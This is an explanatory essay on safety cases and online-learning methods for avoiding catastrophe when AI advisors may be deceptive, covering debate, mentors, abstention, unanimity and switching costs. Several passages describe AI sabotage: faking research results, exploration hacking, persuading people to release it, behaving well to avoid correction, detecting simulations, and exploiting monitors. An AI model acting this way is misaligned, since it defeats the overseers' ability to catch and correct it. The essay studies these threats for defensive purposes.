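A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute used Christiano's condition to outline a safety case for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. They focused on the risk that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

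In the sketch, one copy of the AI answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. A second copy runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. The researchers send the second copy a question, it works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

Debate provides the training signal. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a model that simulates human judgment decides who wins. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because each side gains by exposing the other's errors. The safety case makes four claims:

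1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because debates continue to score every action and developers retrain the AI every k steps.
4. An AI with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because that would take at least Z bad actions.

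For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most 0.1% of them are bad. It can then take about 10 bad actions, so if sabotage requires 50, the run is safe. The limit must hold within each run, because an average of 0.1% over 1,000 such runs would allow all 10,000 bad actions to occur in a single run. The researchers must also prevent runs from coordinating, which is the purpose of the resets.

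A footnote gives a version of the argument in terms of regret, with a bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to T because debate never catches some errors, and retraining on the same debates does not remove them. A judge that is wrong at a constant rate has the same effect on Hedge. Suppose ε′ is 1% and k is 1. Ignoring constants, both terms are 100ρ at 10,000 decisions. At a million, the first is 1,000ρ and the second is 10,000ρ. The bound per decision never falls below ρ/100, so the AI is not strictly no-regret, and the argument depends on ρ being small.

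Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim fails by definition if a few bad actions can cause disaster. The third fails because retraining cannot help if the disaster comes first, so the AI may have behaved well during training only to avoid correction. They think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed for later ones.

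They suggest two ways to extend the argument. One is to debate candidate actions before the AI takes any of them, which would catch some errors in time. The other is to look for situations in which the AI would behave badly and use them in training. They also consider it plausible that human judges miss mostly minor errors, which would do little harm. This seems optimistic for a deceptive AI, which has most reason to hide its most harmful actions.

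### Doubts about the safety case

In the discussion of the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one commenter doubted that even the isolated datacentre would stay low-stakes. The commenter expected the debaters, the simulated judge, or all of them together to persuade a person to let them out. Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch and added that the AI might also interfere with its own retraining. But she was more optimistic that other safeguards could deal with these problems for a useful period, during which debate would help catch subtler sabotage.

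If the AI can persuade its overseers to change the rules, then ρ depends on what people might agree to after talking to the AI, and is not a fixed property of the datacentre. Limiting the AI's direct access to the outside world is therefore not enough to show that the stakes are low.

Another commenter questioned the first claim. An AI might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, a problem known as exploration hacking. For example, a debater could choose not to point out a flaw it wants people to miss. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that the AI is not passing up large rewards in this way, but admit that nobody yet knows how to get it. The commenter argued that a general solution would have to make the AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a secret password, and that this is almost as hard as aligning the AI.

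### Small errors that add up

A series of low-stakes decisions can still lead to a bad overall outcome. Christiano described a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people there did not understand what the steps were leading to, an AI could still do enormous damage as the situation deteriorated "in a thousand tiny pieces".

The UK AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Unexploitable search*, considers an AI that never gives a wrong answer. Most research and programming tasks have many acceptable solutions, and a deceptive AI could always choose the one that serves its own plan. It might give sound advice on which experiments to run but never mention a problem the researchers have overlooked, or write working code that makes a later attack easier. If the learner scores each answer separately, the loss is 0 every time, and Hedge never reduces the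 AI's weight.

The proposed remedy is to make the AI choose unpredictably among good solutions. It uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test does not flag her output, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce a similar output that earns as much reward and is not flagged. Otherwise Alice wins.

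If Alice always favours outputs that serve one hidden aim, Bob can choose a test that flags them, so her best strategy is to spread her choices over all the high-reward solutions. If every harmful output has a harmless counterpart that earns a similar reward, at least half of her outputs should then be harmless.

A safeguard that leaves a 50% chance of harm would be useless against a single catastrophic action, but it could be valuable against a plan that needs many steps. If a plan requires 20 particular choices and each has an independent 50% chance of being made as the AI wants, the plan succeeds about once in a million attempts.

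One commenter objected that Bob could use tests that label good outputs "evil", so the game might push an honest Alice into causing harm half the time. The reply was that honest behaviour leaves many more options open than pursuing one hidden aim, so the game should mostly penalise pursuing the hidden aim. But according to the same reply, making all harmful outputs rare, as high-stakes settings require, would take a much stronger assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code. The game is therefore still a proposal for low-stakes settings, and its proof assumes players with unlimited computing power.

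Small errors can add up even if no AI intends harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research by AI agents could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model while honestly believing it is safe. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. Nobody can test directly whether a powerful model would cause a disaster, so researchers must combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal states.

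Many pieces of evidence may share the same flaw. Suppose ten papers support the conclusion that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in ten. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and training them to satisfy human reviewers favours the mistakes that reviewers miss.

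Each paper in this example looks low-stakes, since an error in one would do little harm. But the decision to deploy the next model is high-stakes, and it depends on all ten papers. A regret bound adds up the losses of separate decisions, so it would not reflect this danger if the learner scored each paper on its own. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the company here might deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

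They conclude that existing debate methods do not solve this problem, because these methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are related. A company could ask an agent to select a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer connections to check, but it would have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a small set of new studies that capture what the whole body of research has found, so that human reviewers would have far less to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the studies had preserved.

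## Asking, abstaining and requiring agreement to avoid catastrophe

A learner that relies only on its advisors' past records cannot rule out the first catastrophe. It can do better if it inspects actions before they take effect, asks someone it trusts, declines to act, or acts only when its advisors agree. Each method requires an assumption that Hedge does not.

### Inspecting actions before they take effect

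The AI safety researchers Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey modelled a learner that can safely try out some actions, for example in a simulation or by having people assess them. Each recommendation has a reward between 0 and 1 and a probability C of causing a catastrophe. The recommendation's payoff is the reward minus C/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cancels the maximum reward of 1.

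In each round the learner draws an advisor and then decides at random whether to inspect its recommendation. If the learner inspects, it sees the reward and the risk but receives no payoff. Otherwise, the recommendation takes effect and the learner receives the payoff without seeing it.

A standard bandit rule would have regret proportional to 1/τ on these payoffs. Taylor and Carey remove this factor in two steps:

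1. The learner caps the penalty for risk at a number z, so it records the reward minus C/τ or the reward minus z, whichever is higher.
2. It inspects a recommendation with a probability of at least C/(τz), which reaches 1 when the penalty reaches the cap.

An action whose penalty exceeds the cap therefore never takes effect, and for every other action the capped payoff equals the true one. The learner also inspects every recommendation with some minimum probability, so it keeps learning about all of them. With suitable settings, the regret and the number of inspections are both of order T^(5/6), however small τ is.

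In the running example, the cap is about 4.6, the minimum inspection rate is about 22%, and the regret bound, T^(5/6) ignoring constants, is about 2,150. This bound keeps catastrophes rare. One option is always safe and never has a negative payoff, so the learner's total payoff is at least −2,150. Its rewards total at most 10,000, so its risk penalties total at most 12,150. With τ at one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is at most about 0.012.

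The method needs an always-safe option, which a car on a motorway may not have. It also needs an estimate of each recommendation's risk before the inspection. These estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be too high, which is hard to ensure when the advisors are deceptive. If a model disguises a catastrophic software change so well that its estimated risk is near zero, the learner inspects the change only 22% of the time and lets it through the other 78%. A model could also behave well in a simulation if it recognises that it is in one.

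In Christiano's framework of "learning with catastrophes", the inspections happen during training. An overseer can judge any record of behaviour, real or invented, and a single catastrophe in real use counts as complete failure. The trainer searches for situations in which the system would act catastrophically, adds them to the training data with a penalty, and repeats until the search finds none. An exhaustive search would take far too long, so Christiano suggested training a second AI to do the searching. He also warned that a powerful system's harmful actions might look inoffensive to a human judge, so the overseer would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

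### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a trusted source, usually a person, that the learner can ask for the right action but should consult sparingly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely a learner can ask and still be about as safe as its mentor.

Each round's score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the probability of getting through all the rounds. A score of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a high average, but the product is only 0.37. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the goal is for this difference to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner learns only from the mentor's actions. It never sees the scores, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely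 it was.

The learner also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation with n numbers and assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action from one situation in another lowers the score by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't infer which is safe from what it knows about other sections. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it chooses the risky action about 450,000 times. With L = 1, each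 of these choices carries an average risk of 0.000025, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. The class may contain infinitely many policies, but it must not be able to produce every possible pattern of answers. The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations:

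1. The learner makes a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, with probability p, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every policy on the list that would have acted differently receives a loss of 1, and the learner updates the weights as in Hedge.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
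4. It searches its stored answers for situations in which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest one is more than a distance r away, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
5. If a stored situation is close enough, it takes the proposed action without asking.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the settings are p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner departs from the mentor's action about 100 times. Each time, the mentor has already taken the learner's chosen action in a situation at most 0.0001 away. If L = 1, each departure therefore adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01.

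In general, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives both for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret | Share of rounds with a question | Rounds needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10^10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 10^22 |
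| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10^42 |

When ten numbers describe each input, the learner asks for help in most rounds and may still be far less safe than the mentor. Describing a software change would probably take many more. The theorem is therefore better evidence that safe learning is possible in principle than that a team could rely on it.

The eight AI models could serve as the list of policies if one of them always acts as the mentor would. With n = 1, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the learner would make at most about 90 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be at most 0.19 below the mentor's. It would need about 2,150 random questions, plus those about unfamiliar situations.

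A deceptive model most threatens the assumption of local generalization. Changing one character in a program can turn a safe change into a disastrous one, although a simple measure of distance would treat the two as nearly identical. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable description of the situations exists and that the learner can detect when it is far from anything familiar. But this is hard to detect when a model is trying to make a dangerous case look routine. Without some such assumption, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that success is impossible even for fairly simple classes of policies.

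### Environments that never reset

The first model compares the learner and the mentor on the same situations, so it does not account for bad actions that lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the learner's whole path with the path the mentor would have taken from the same start, much as policy regret does. The learner is never reset to an earlier state. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and only a mentor can reveal which is which.

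The proof first turns any learner that needs full feedback into one that learns only from random questions. It then adds the familiarity test, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The second step changes the bounds slightly. Regret is now of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds and n = 1, the regret is about 0.03 and the learner asks in about 3% of rounds. With n = 10, these rise to 0.53 and 53%.

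The guarantee for reward is weaker. A 3% chance of ruin early in a million rounds would reduce expected reward by about 30,000. This loss grows with the number of rounds T, but more slowly than T, and the paper's bound on lost reward grows at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

### Abstaining without a mentor

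A team may have no mentor available when it must make a decision. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can either commit, meaning follow an existing policy, or abstain. Abstaining always has a reward of 0. Committing has a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

They assume that committing is beneficial in one completely familiar situation and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The learner gets a noisy observation of the reward only when it commits.

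Suppose every situation in 10,000 rounds is at distance 10,000 from the familiar one, and L = 1. The reward for committing might always be 1 or always be −9,999, and the learner cannot tell which without trying. A single attempt loses 9,999 in the bad case, while abstaining throughout forgoes 10,000 in the good case. Caution therefore cannot guarantee a small regret if every situation is unfamiliar.

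Their algorithm explores only where a mistake is affordable:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and divides it into small cubes.
2. Outside the region it always abstains.
3. Inside a cube it commits and keeps the average reward.
4. Once the average is so low that committing there is almost certainly harmful, it abstains in that cube permanently.

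With 10,000 rounds and L = 1, the radius is about 9.2. The learner still causes some harm, but no single commitment causes a loss of much more than 9, which is tolerable.

For situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus the expected number of situations outside the region. The regret per round tends to zero, but slowly. A learner that always abstained would have regret of at most T, and even with n = 1 and no situations outside the region, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds, ignoring constants. Liaw and Plaut note that the algorithm wastes information, because it learns nothing about a cube from its neighbours.

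A deceptive model could also exploit the averages by building up a good record in a cube and then acting badly there. This is ruled out by the theorem's assumption that the reward depends only on the situation, apart from random noise, and does not change over time.

Abstaining must also be harmless. A team can usually skip a software change, but a surgeon cannot stop halfway through an operation, and a company under cyberattack may lose more by waiting than by acting.

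### Acting only on agreement

If inaction is safe, a learner with eight advisors can avoid catastrophe more simply by acting only when all eight recommend the same action. As long as one advisor is honest and never recommends a harmful action, the learner never causes a catastrophe, because every action it takes has that advisor's support. The learner doesn't need to know which advisor is honest, and it needs no records or feedback. In the earlier attack with three decisive rounds, a learner that requires unanimity does nothing in those rounds, whereas even the best rule that always had to act would cause an average of 1.5 catastrophes.

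Requiring all advisors to agree lets a single hostile advisor block every action by always disagreeing. If doing nothing has a loss of 0.3 per decision, the learner then loses 3,000 over 10,000 decisions. Honest advisors can also block actions by accident. If each of eight honest models independently departs from the standard answer 5% of the time, all eight give that answer in only about 66% of rounds. Having the models vote on whether one proposed action is safe would avoid disagreements between equally good solutions, but a hostile model could still reject every proposal.

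The honest advisor must also be very reliable. If it overlooks 1% of harmful proposals and the other seven propose a harmful action in every round, about 100 harmful actions get through in 10,000 rounds.

A lower threshold makes it harder for hostile advisors to block an action, but needs more honest advisors to prevent harm. If the learner acts when five of eight advisors agree, harm requires at least five hostile advisors, or an honest one that errs. Three or fewer hostile advisors cannot block an action that five others recommend.

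A mentor removes the blocking problem if one advisor always recommends what the mentor would do. Whenever the remaining advisors disagree, the learner asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and permanently drops every advisor that recommended something else. A hostile advisor can therefore block agreement only once. Each question eliminates at least one advisor, so the learner asks at most seven questions in 10,000 rounds. When the remaining advisors all agree, they recommend the mentor's action, because the advisor that matches the mentor is still among them. The learner therefore acts as the mentor would in every round.

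### Agreement among explanations

Exact elimination fails if the mentor sometimes varies its actions at random, because even an accurate model of the mentor then makes wrong predictions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead assigns a probability to each of many possible models and updates these probabilities whenever the learner sees the mentor act. In each round, the learner takes the few most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

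For example, suppose three credible models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to action X, and the rest to action Y. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, which is 0.6 for X and 0.1 for Y, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one credible model assigned X a probability of zero, the learner would never take X without asking.

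As long as the true model stays among the credible ones, the learner is never more likely than the mentor to choose a given action on its own, so if the mentor would never cause some event, the learner doesn't cause it either. The parameter α sets the minimum belief a model needs to count as credible. The true model stays credible with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial share of belief. With eight equally likely models, α = 1/800 makes this probability at least 99%.

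The bound on questions is extremely loose. For these eight models and two actions, it would allow the learner to ask in each of the first 200 billion rounds. The learner asked far less often in a simulation where it imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

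The guarantee about events also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the learner or the mentor chose it. A model that can read the logs could tell who chose each action and cause trouble only when the learner is acting alone.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can do better than its mentor, which an imitator does not try to do. The agent keeps enough of the most credible world models to cover a share β of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It consults the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or when a randomly drawn pair of credible models, one of the world and one of the mentor, suggests that the mentor could do considerably better.

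The safety proof uses a pessimistic twin of the true world model. The twin makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence from before the event can't distinguish the two models, just as a track record can't distinguish an honest advisor from one that is waiting to do harm. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks.

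The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial share of belief. If that share is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for the bound to guarantee a probability of at most 1%. Nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance, but the set of world models must be rich enough to include the twin. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero. They give no rate for either result, and computing the agent is practical only for very simple sets of models.

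*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets definite rates by allowing only finitely many hypotheses about the world and the mentor. The learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. At intervals, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans the best action under it. If even one of the other remaining hypotheses implies that the mentor would never take that action, the learner delegates the decision to the mentor.

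The mentor must never do permanent damage and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action. Even if it otherwise performs poorly, the learner still approaches the best possible performance. For a learner that plans about a million rounds ahead, the loss is around 32,000 and the number of delegations around 32. These figures leave out constants, which grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

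Vetoes are less dangerous in these methods than in a committee of AI models. A false hypothesis has no aims, and the learner stops believing it if it keeps mispredicting what the learner observes. But a hostile advisor can choose when to object, and if nobody checks the blocked action, the learner never finds out whether the objection was justified.

### Who can be the mentor

Hedge needs none of the help that these methods require.

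| Method | What it needs that Hedge does not | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Realistic trials, risk estimates that are never too low, one option that is always safe | About T^(5/6) rounds spent on inspections |
| Asking when a situation is unfamiliar | A safe mentor, similar risks in similar situations | Many questions unless a few numbers describe each situation |
| Abstention | A safe default, similar risks in similar situations, rewards that don't change over time | No benefit in unfamiliar situations, some harm in familiar ones |
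| Unanimity | A safe default, one advisor that never recommends harm | One hostile advisor can block everything |
| Pessimism, imitation and delegation | A safe mentor, the truth among the possibilities considered | Heavy computation or many questions |

If all eight models are suspect, none of them can be the mentor. Choosing the one with the best record would bring back the problem the mentor was supposed to solve. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a person or a policy already known to be safe, such as an older and simpler program. A person is the obvious choice for software changes, but answering 2,150 questions at ten minutes each would take about 360 hours.

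People can also be deceived. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry out anything so complicated. In the methods above, the mentor supplies an action rather than judging one that an AI proposes. A programmer might approve a model's subtly sabotaged change but would be unlikely to write the same change independently. The team should therefore get the mentor's answer before revealing what the models recommend.

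The mentor's mistakes matter more if the learner permanently drops advisors that disagree with the mentor. One wrong answer from the mentor can eliminate the only honest model, and the seven hostile ones can then agree on a harmful action without objection. Tolerating occasional disagreement keeps the honest model but also gives hostile models more chances to object.

As the models become more capable, people may no longer be able to do the work themselves, and then they cannot safely demonstrate it as mentors. If inaction is harmless, the mentor can always answer "do nothing", so asking amounts to abstaining. If inaction is dangerous too, none of these guarantees applies. For applications with no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

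## The cost of switching between advisors

Switching advisors usually causes some loss, though rarely a catastrophic one. Suppose one of the eight models has moved half of a company's records to a new database when the learner switches to another model, which recommends the old one. The company must then undo the work, and the new model has to work out why the code looks the way it does. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) gives the example of changing financial advisors, which can mean cancelling one contract, signing another, reinvesting the money, and getting a reputation that makes other advisors reluctant to negotiate. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) points out that a small server may have room for only a few prediction models, and must then download a replacement whenever it changes model.

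The usual way to account for all this is a switching cost, a fixed penalty each time the learner changes advisors. In the running example, each switch adds 5 to the learner's loss, as much as five completely wrong decisions. The learner's regret now includes these penalties, while the comparator has none because the learner would have followed it from the start.

### What fresh draws cost

Ordinary Hedge draws an advisor at random in every round. If all eight models have equal weights, the learner switches with probability 7/8 each round, or about 8,750 times in 10,000 rounds. At 5 per switch, the charges total about 43,750, more than four times the most it could lose by following bad advice throughout. Even if one model holds 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the learner switches about 1,890 times.

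Switching can also be expensive without a switching fee. In *Regret Minimization for Online Buffering Problems Using the Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler describe a buyer who uses a quarter of a unit of fuel per step and has a tank that holds one unit. The price of fuel alternates between 0 and 1. One plan fills the tank at the first free step of every four-step cycle. The other starts with half a tank and fills it at the second free step. A buyer who stays with either plan never pays for fuel.

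A buyer who tosses a coin between the plans at every step has a 1/16 chance of picking the wrong plan at every free step in two consecutive cycles. The tank is then empty for the whole second cycle, and the buyer pays 1/2 for fuel. The average cost is therefore at least 1/32 per cycle, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though both advisors are perfect.

### The shrinking dartboard

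Geulen and colleagues solved the problem of switching costs with a rule that follows each advisor with the same probability as Hedge in every round but seldom switches. Each advisor has a weight, and all weights start equal. The learner picks its first advisor at random. After each round, every advisor's weight shrinks according to its loss. The learner keeps its current advisor with probability equal to that advisor's new weight divided by its old one. Otherwise, it draws again from all the advisors, with probabilities proportional to their current weights.

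The version in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights as Hedge. If the current advisor just had a loss of ℓ, the learner keeps it with probability exp(−ηℓ) and otherwise redraws from the updated weights. The learner always keeps an advisor whose loss was 0.

To see why the odds match, let wᵢ be advisor i's weight before a round's losses and W the total weight. After the losses, the weight is wᵢ′ = wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ) and the total is W′. Suppose the learner currently follows each advisor with Hedge's probability, wᵢ/W. It can be following advisor i in the next round for two reasons:

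- It was following i and kept it. The probability is (wᵢ/W) × exp(−ηℓᵢ), which equals wᵢ′/W.
- It redrew and got i. The probability of a redraw is the share of the board that has just disappeared, (W − W′)/W, and a redraw gives i with probability wᵢ′/W′.

Adding these gives

wᵢ′/W + ((W − W′)/W) × (wᵢ′/W′) = wᵢ′/W′

which is Hedge's probability for the next round. The odds match in round 1, when every advisor has probability 1/8, so they match in every later round too. Expected loss depends only on these odds, so Hedge's bound on regret, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, still applies.

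The number of switches is easy to bound. The learner redraws with probability 1 − exp(−ηℓ), which is at most ηℓ and so at most η. Over T rounds it therefore switches at most ηT times in expectation. With a switching cost of c, the total regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8 + cηT

A smaller learning rate now has an extra advantage, because it means fewer switches. The table shows the effect for c = 5.

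| η | Bound on regret from advice | Most switches expected | Switching charges | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | 102 | 408 | 2,039 | 2,141 |
| 0.02 | 129 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,129 |
| 0.0064 | 334 | 64 | 318 | 653 |
| 0.002 | 1,042 | 20 | 100 | 1,142 |

The best rate is about 0.0064, and the bound is about 653, compared with 102 when switching is free. The learner must also stay with bad advisors longer. At this rate, it takes about 158 losses, on average, before it leaves an advisor that is always wrong.

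These figures are too high if one of the models is good, because the expected number of switches is also at most η times the learner's expected loss. If the best model's total loss is 500, a learner with the usual learning rate of 0.041 loses at most 602 and switches at most about 25 times. Its total regret is then at most 225.

*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) got a similar result with a rule called follow the lazy leader. At the start, the learner places evenly spaced marks on a number line for each advisor, shifted by a random amount that then stays fixed. It rounds each advisor's total loss up to the next mark and follows the advisor with the lowest rounded total. If the marks are 100 apart, an advisor's rounded total changes only once per 100 units of loss, so the leader seldom changes.

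These limits on switching hold on average, so an unlucky run can exceed them. That matters to a team that can make only a fixed number of switches. Altschuler and Talwar gave the first rules that keep both regret and switches near the best possible order with high probability. They also showed that under a hard limit of S switches, when S is below about √(T ln N), or 144 here, the best possible regret is of order (T ln N)/S. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, that is about 208 for 100 switches and 1,040 for 20.

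### When the learner sees only one loss

The results above hold only under full feedback. Under bandit feedback, the standard method is to divide the rounds into blocks, follow one advisor throughout each block, and treat each block as a single decision. With blocks of 31 rounds, there are 323 blocks and at most 322 switches. The earlier bandit bound, applied to the blocks, limits regret from the advice to about 3,214, and the switches add at most 1,610. The total of about 4,820 is nearly half of the maximum possible loss.

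The bound also grows faster with the number of rounds. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no learner can do better than order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, whereas √T is possible with full feedback. A hundred times as many rounds multiplies √T by 10 and T^(2/3) by about 22.

The proof uses an adversary that secretly picks one advisor and makes its loss lower than everyone else's by a small gap in every round. All the losses also rise and fall together at random. The learner sees only one loss per round, say 0.47, and can't tell whether it came from the good advisor in a bad round or a bad advisor in a good one. If the learner stays with the same advisor, it sees only the common movement. Only switching reveals the gap, and random noise obscures it even then, so the learner needs many switches to be sure of it.

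If the good advisor is better than the others by ε per round, a learner needs roughly 1/ε² switches to identify it. Suppose ε is T^(−1/3), which is about 0.046 for 10,000 rounds, and each switch adds 1 to the loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding the good advisor takes about 464 switches. Failing to find it adds 0.046 to the loss in most rounds, which also totals about 464. The learner could lose less if the gap were larger, because it would need fewer switches to detect it, or if the gap were smaller, because missing it would add less loss per round.

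To create the common movement, Dekel and colleagues set each round's level by adding noise to the level of an earlier round, found by writing the round number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. In the running example, each level is then the sum of at most 14 noise terms, so the losses stay between 0 and 1, and a single switch gives the learner at most 14 noisy comparisons. If the levels were independent from round to round, the learner could follow each advisor for a long stretch and compare the averages, with only seven switches. If each level were the previous round's level plus noise, the losses would soon drift outside the range from 0 to 1.

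Dekel and colleagues show that regret grows with the cube root of the switching cost, so raising the cost from 1 to 5 multiplies regret by about 1.7. They also show that an adversary can force any bandit rule with regret of order √T when switching is free to make a number of switches roughly proportional to T. A team therefore can't rely on a standard bandit rule to switch rarely.

The two 2026 papers sharpen this result. Gan proved that the best possible regret for N advisors has order N^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by (log(T/N))^(2/3), so following one advisor throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's rule switches between two advisors at a random time within a block and gives more weight to losses just before and after the switch, when the common level has had little time to change. It also switches briefly to a newly drawn advisor, more often after a large loss. The logarithmic factor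 is about 3.7 in the running example, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so the practical gain at 10,000 rounds is unclear.

Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues found that extra feedback restores the √T rate if and only if, for every pair of advisors, following one of the two reveals the losses of both. With three models, it is enough if following A also reveals B's loss, following B reveals C's and following C reveals A's. Removing any one of these links returns the rate to T^(2/3). Having one model that reveals all three losses is not enough, because comparing the other two may still require following that model.

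Eight models form 28 pairs, so following a model would have to reveal, on average, the losses of 3.5 of the other seven. A team might manage this by running some of the rejected software changes in a test environment. But the saving only appears in very long runs, because the logarithmic factors alone push the bound above 10,000 in the running example.

### Advisors that can see who is in charge

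The proofs for all the low-switching rules above assume an oblivious adversary, which fixes every loss in advance. An AI advisor may be able to tell whether the learner followed its last recommendation by checking whether the code includes the software change it proposed. Low-switching rules are then dangerous, because the learner will almost certainly follow the same advisor in the next round.

Altschuler and Talwar describe a simple attack for two advisors, which works the same way for eight. In each round, the advisor that the learner followed in the previous round gives advice with a loss of 1, and the other seven give advice with a loss of 0. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round except the first and those in which it switches advisors.

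The dartboard rule with η = 0.0064 switches at most about 64 times in expectation, so it loses at least 9,935 of the 10,000 rounds. The best of the eight models loses at most 1,250, as it does when the learner never randomises. The rule's regret is therefore at least 8,685, compared with a supposed maximum of 334 before switching charges.

Hedge with fresh draws handles the same attack well. The adversary knows which model the learner followed in the last round, but once it knows the weights, this barely helps it predict the next draw. The weights stay nearly equal because the model with the largest total loss is the least likely to be followed and given another loss. The learner therefore follows bad advice in about one round in eight.

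| Under the attack | Dartboard, η = 0.0064 | Hedge with fresh draws, η = 0.041 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | At most 64 | About 8,750 |
| Learner's loss from advice | At least 9,935 | About 1,250 |
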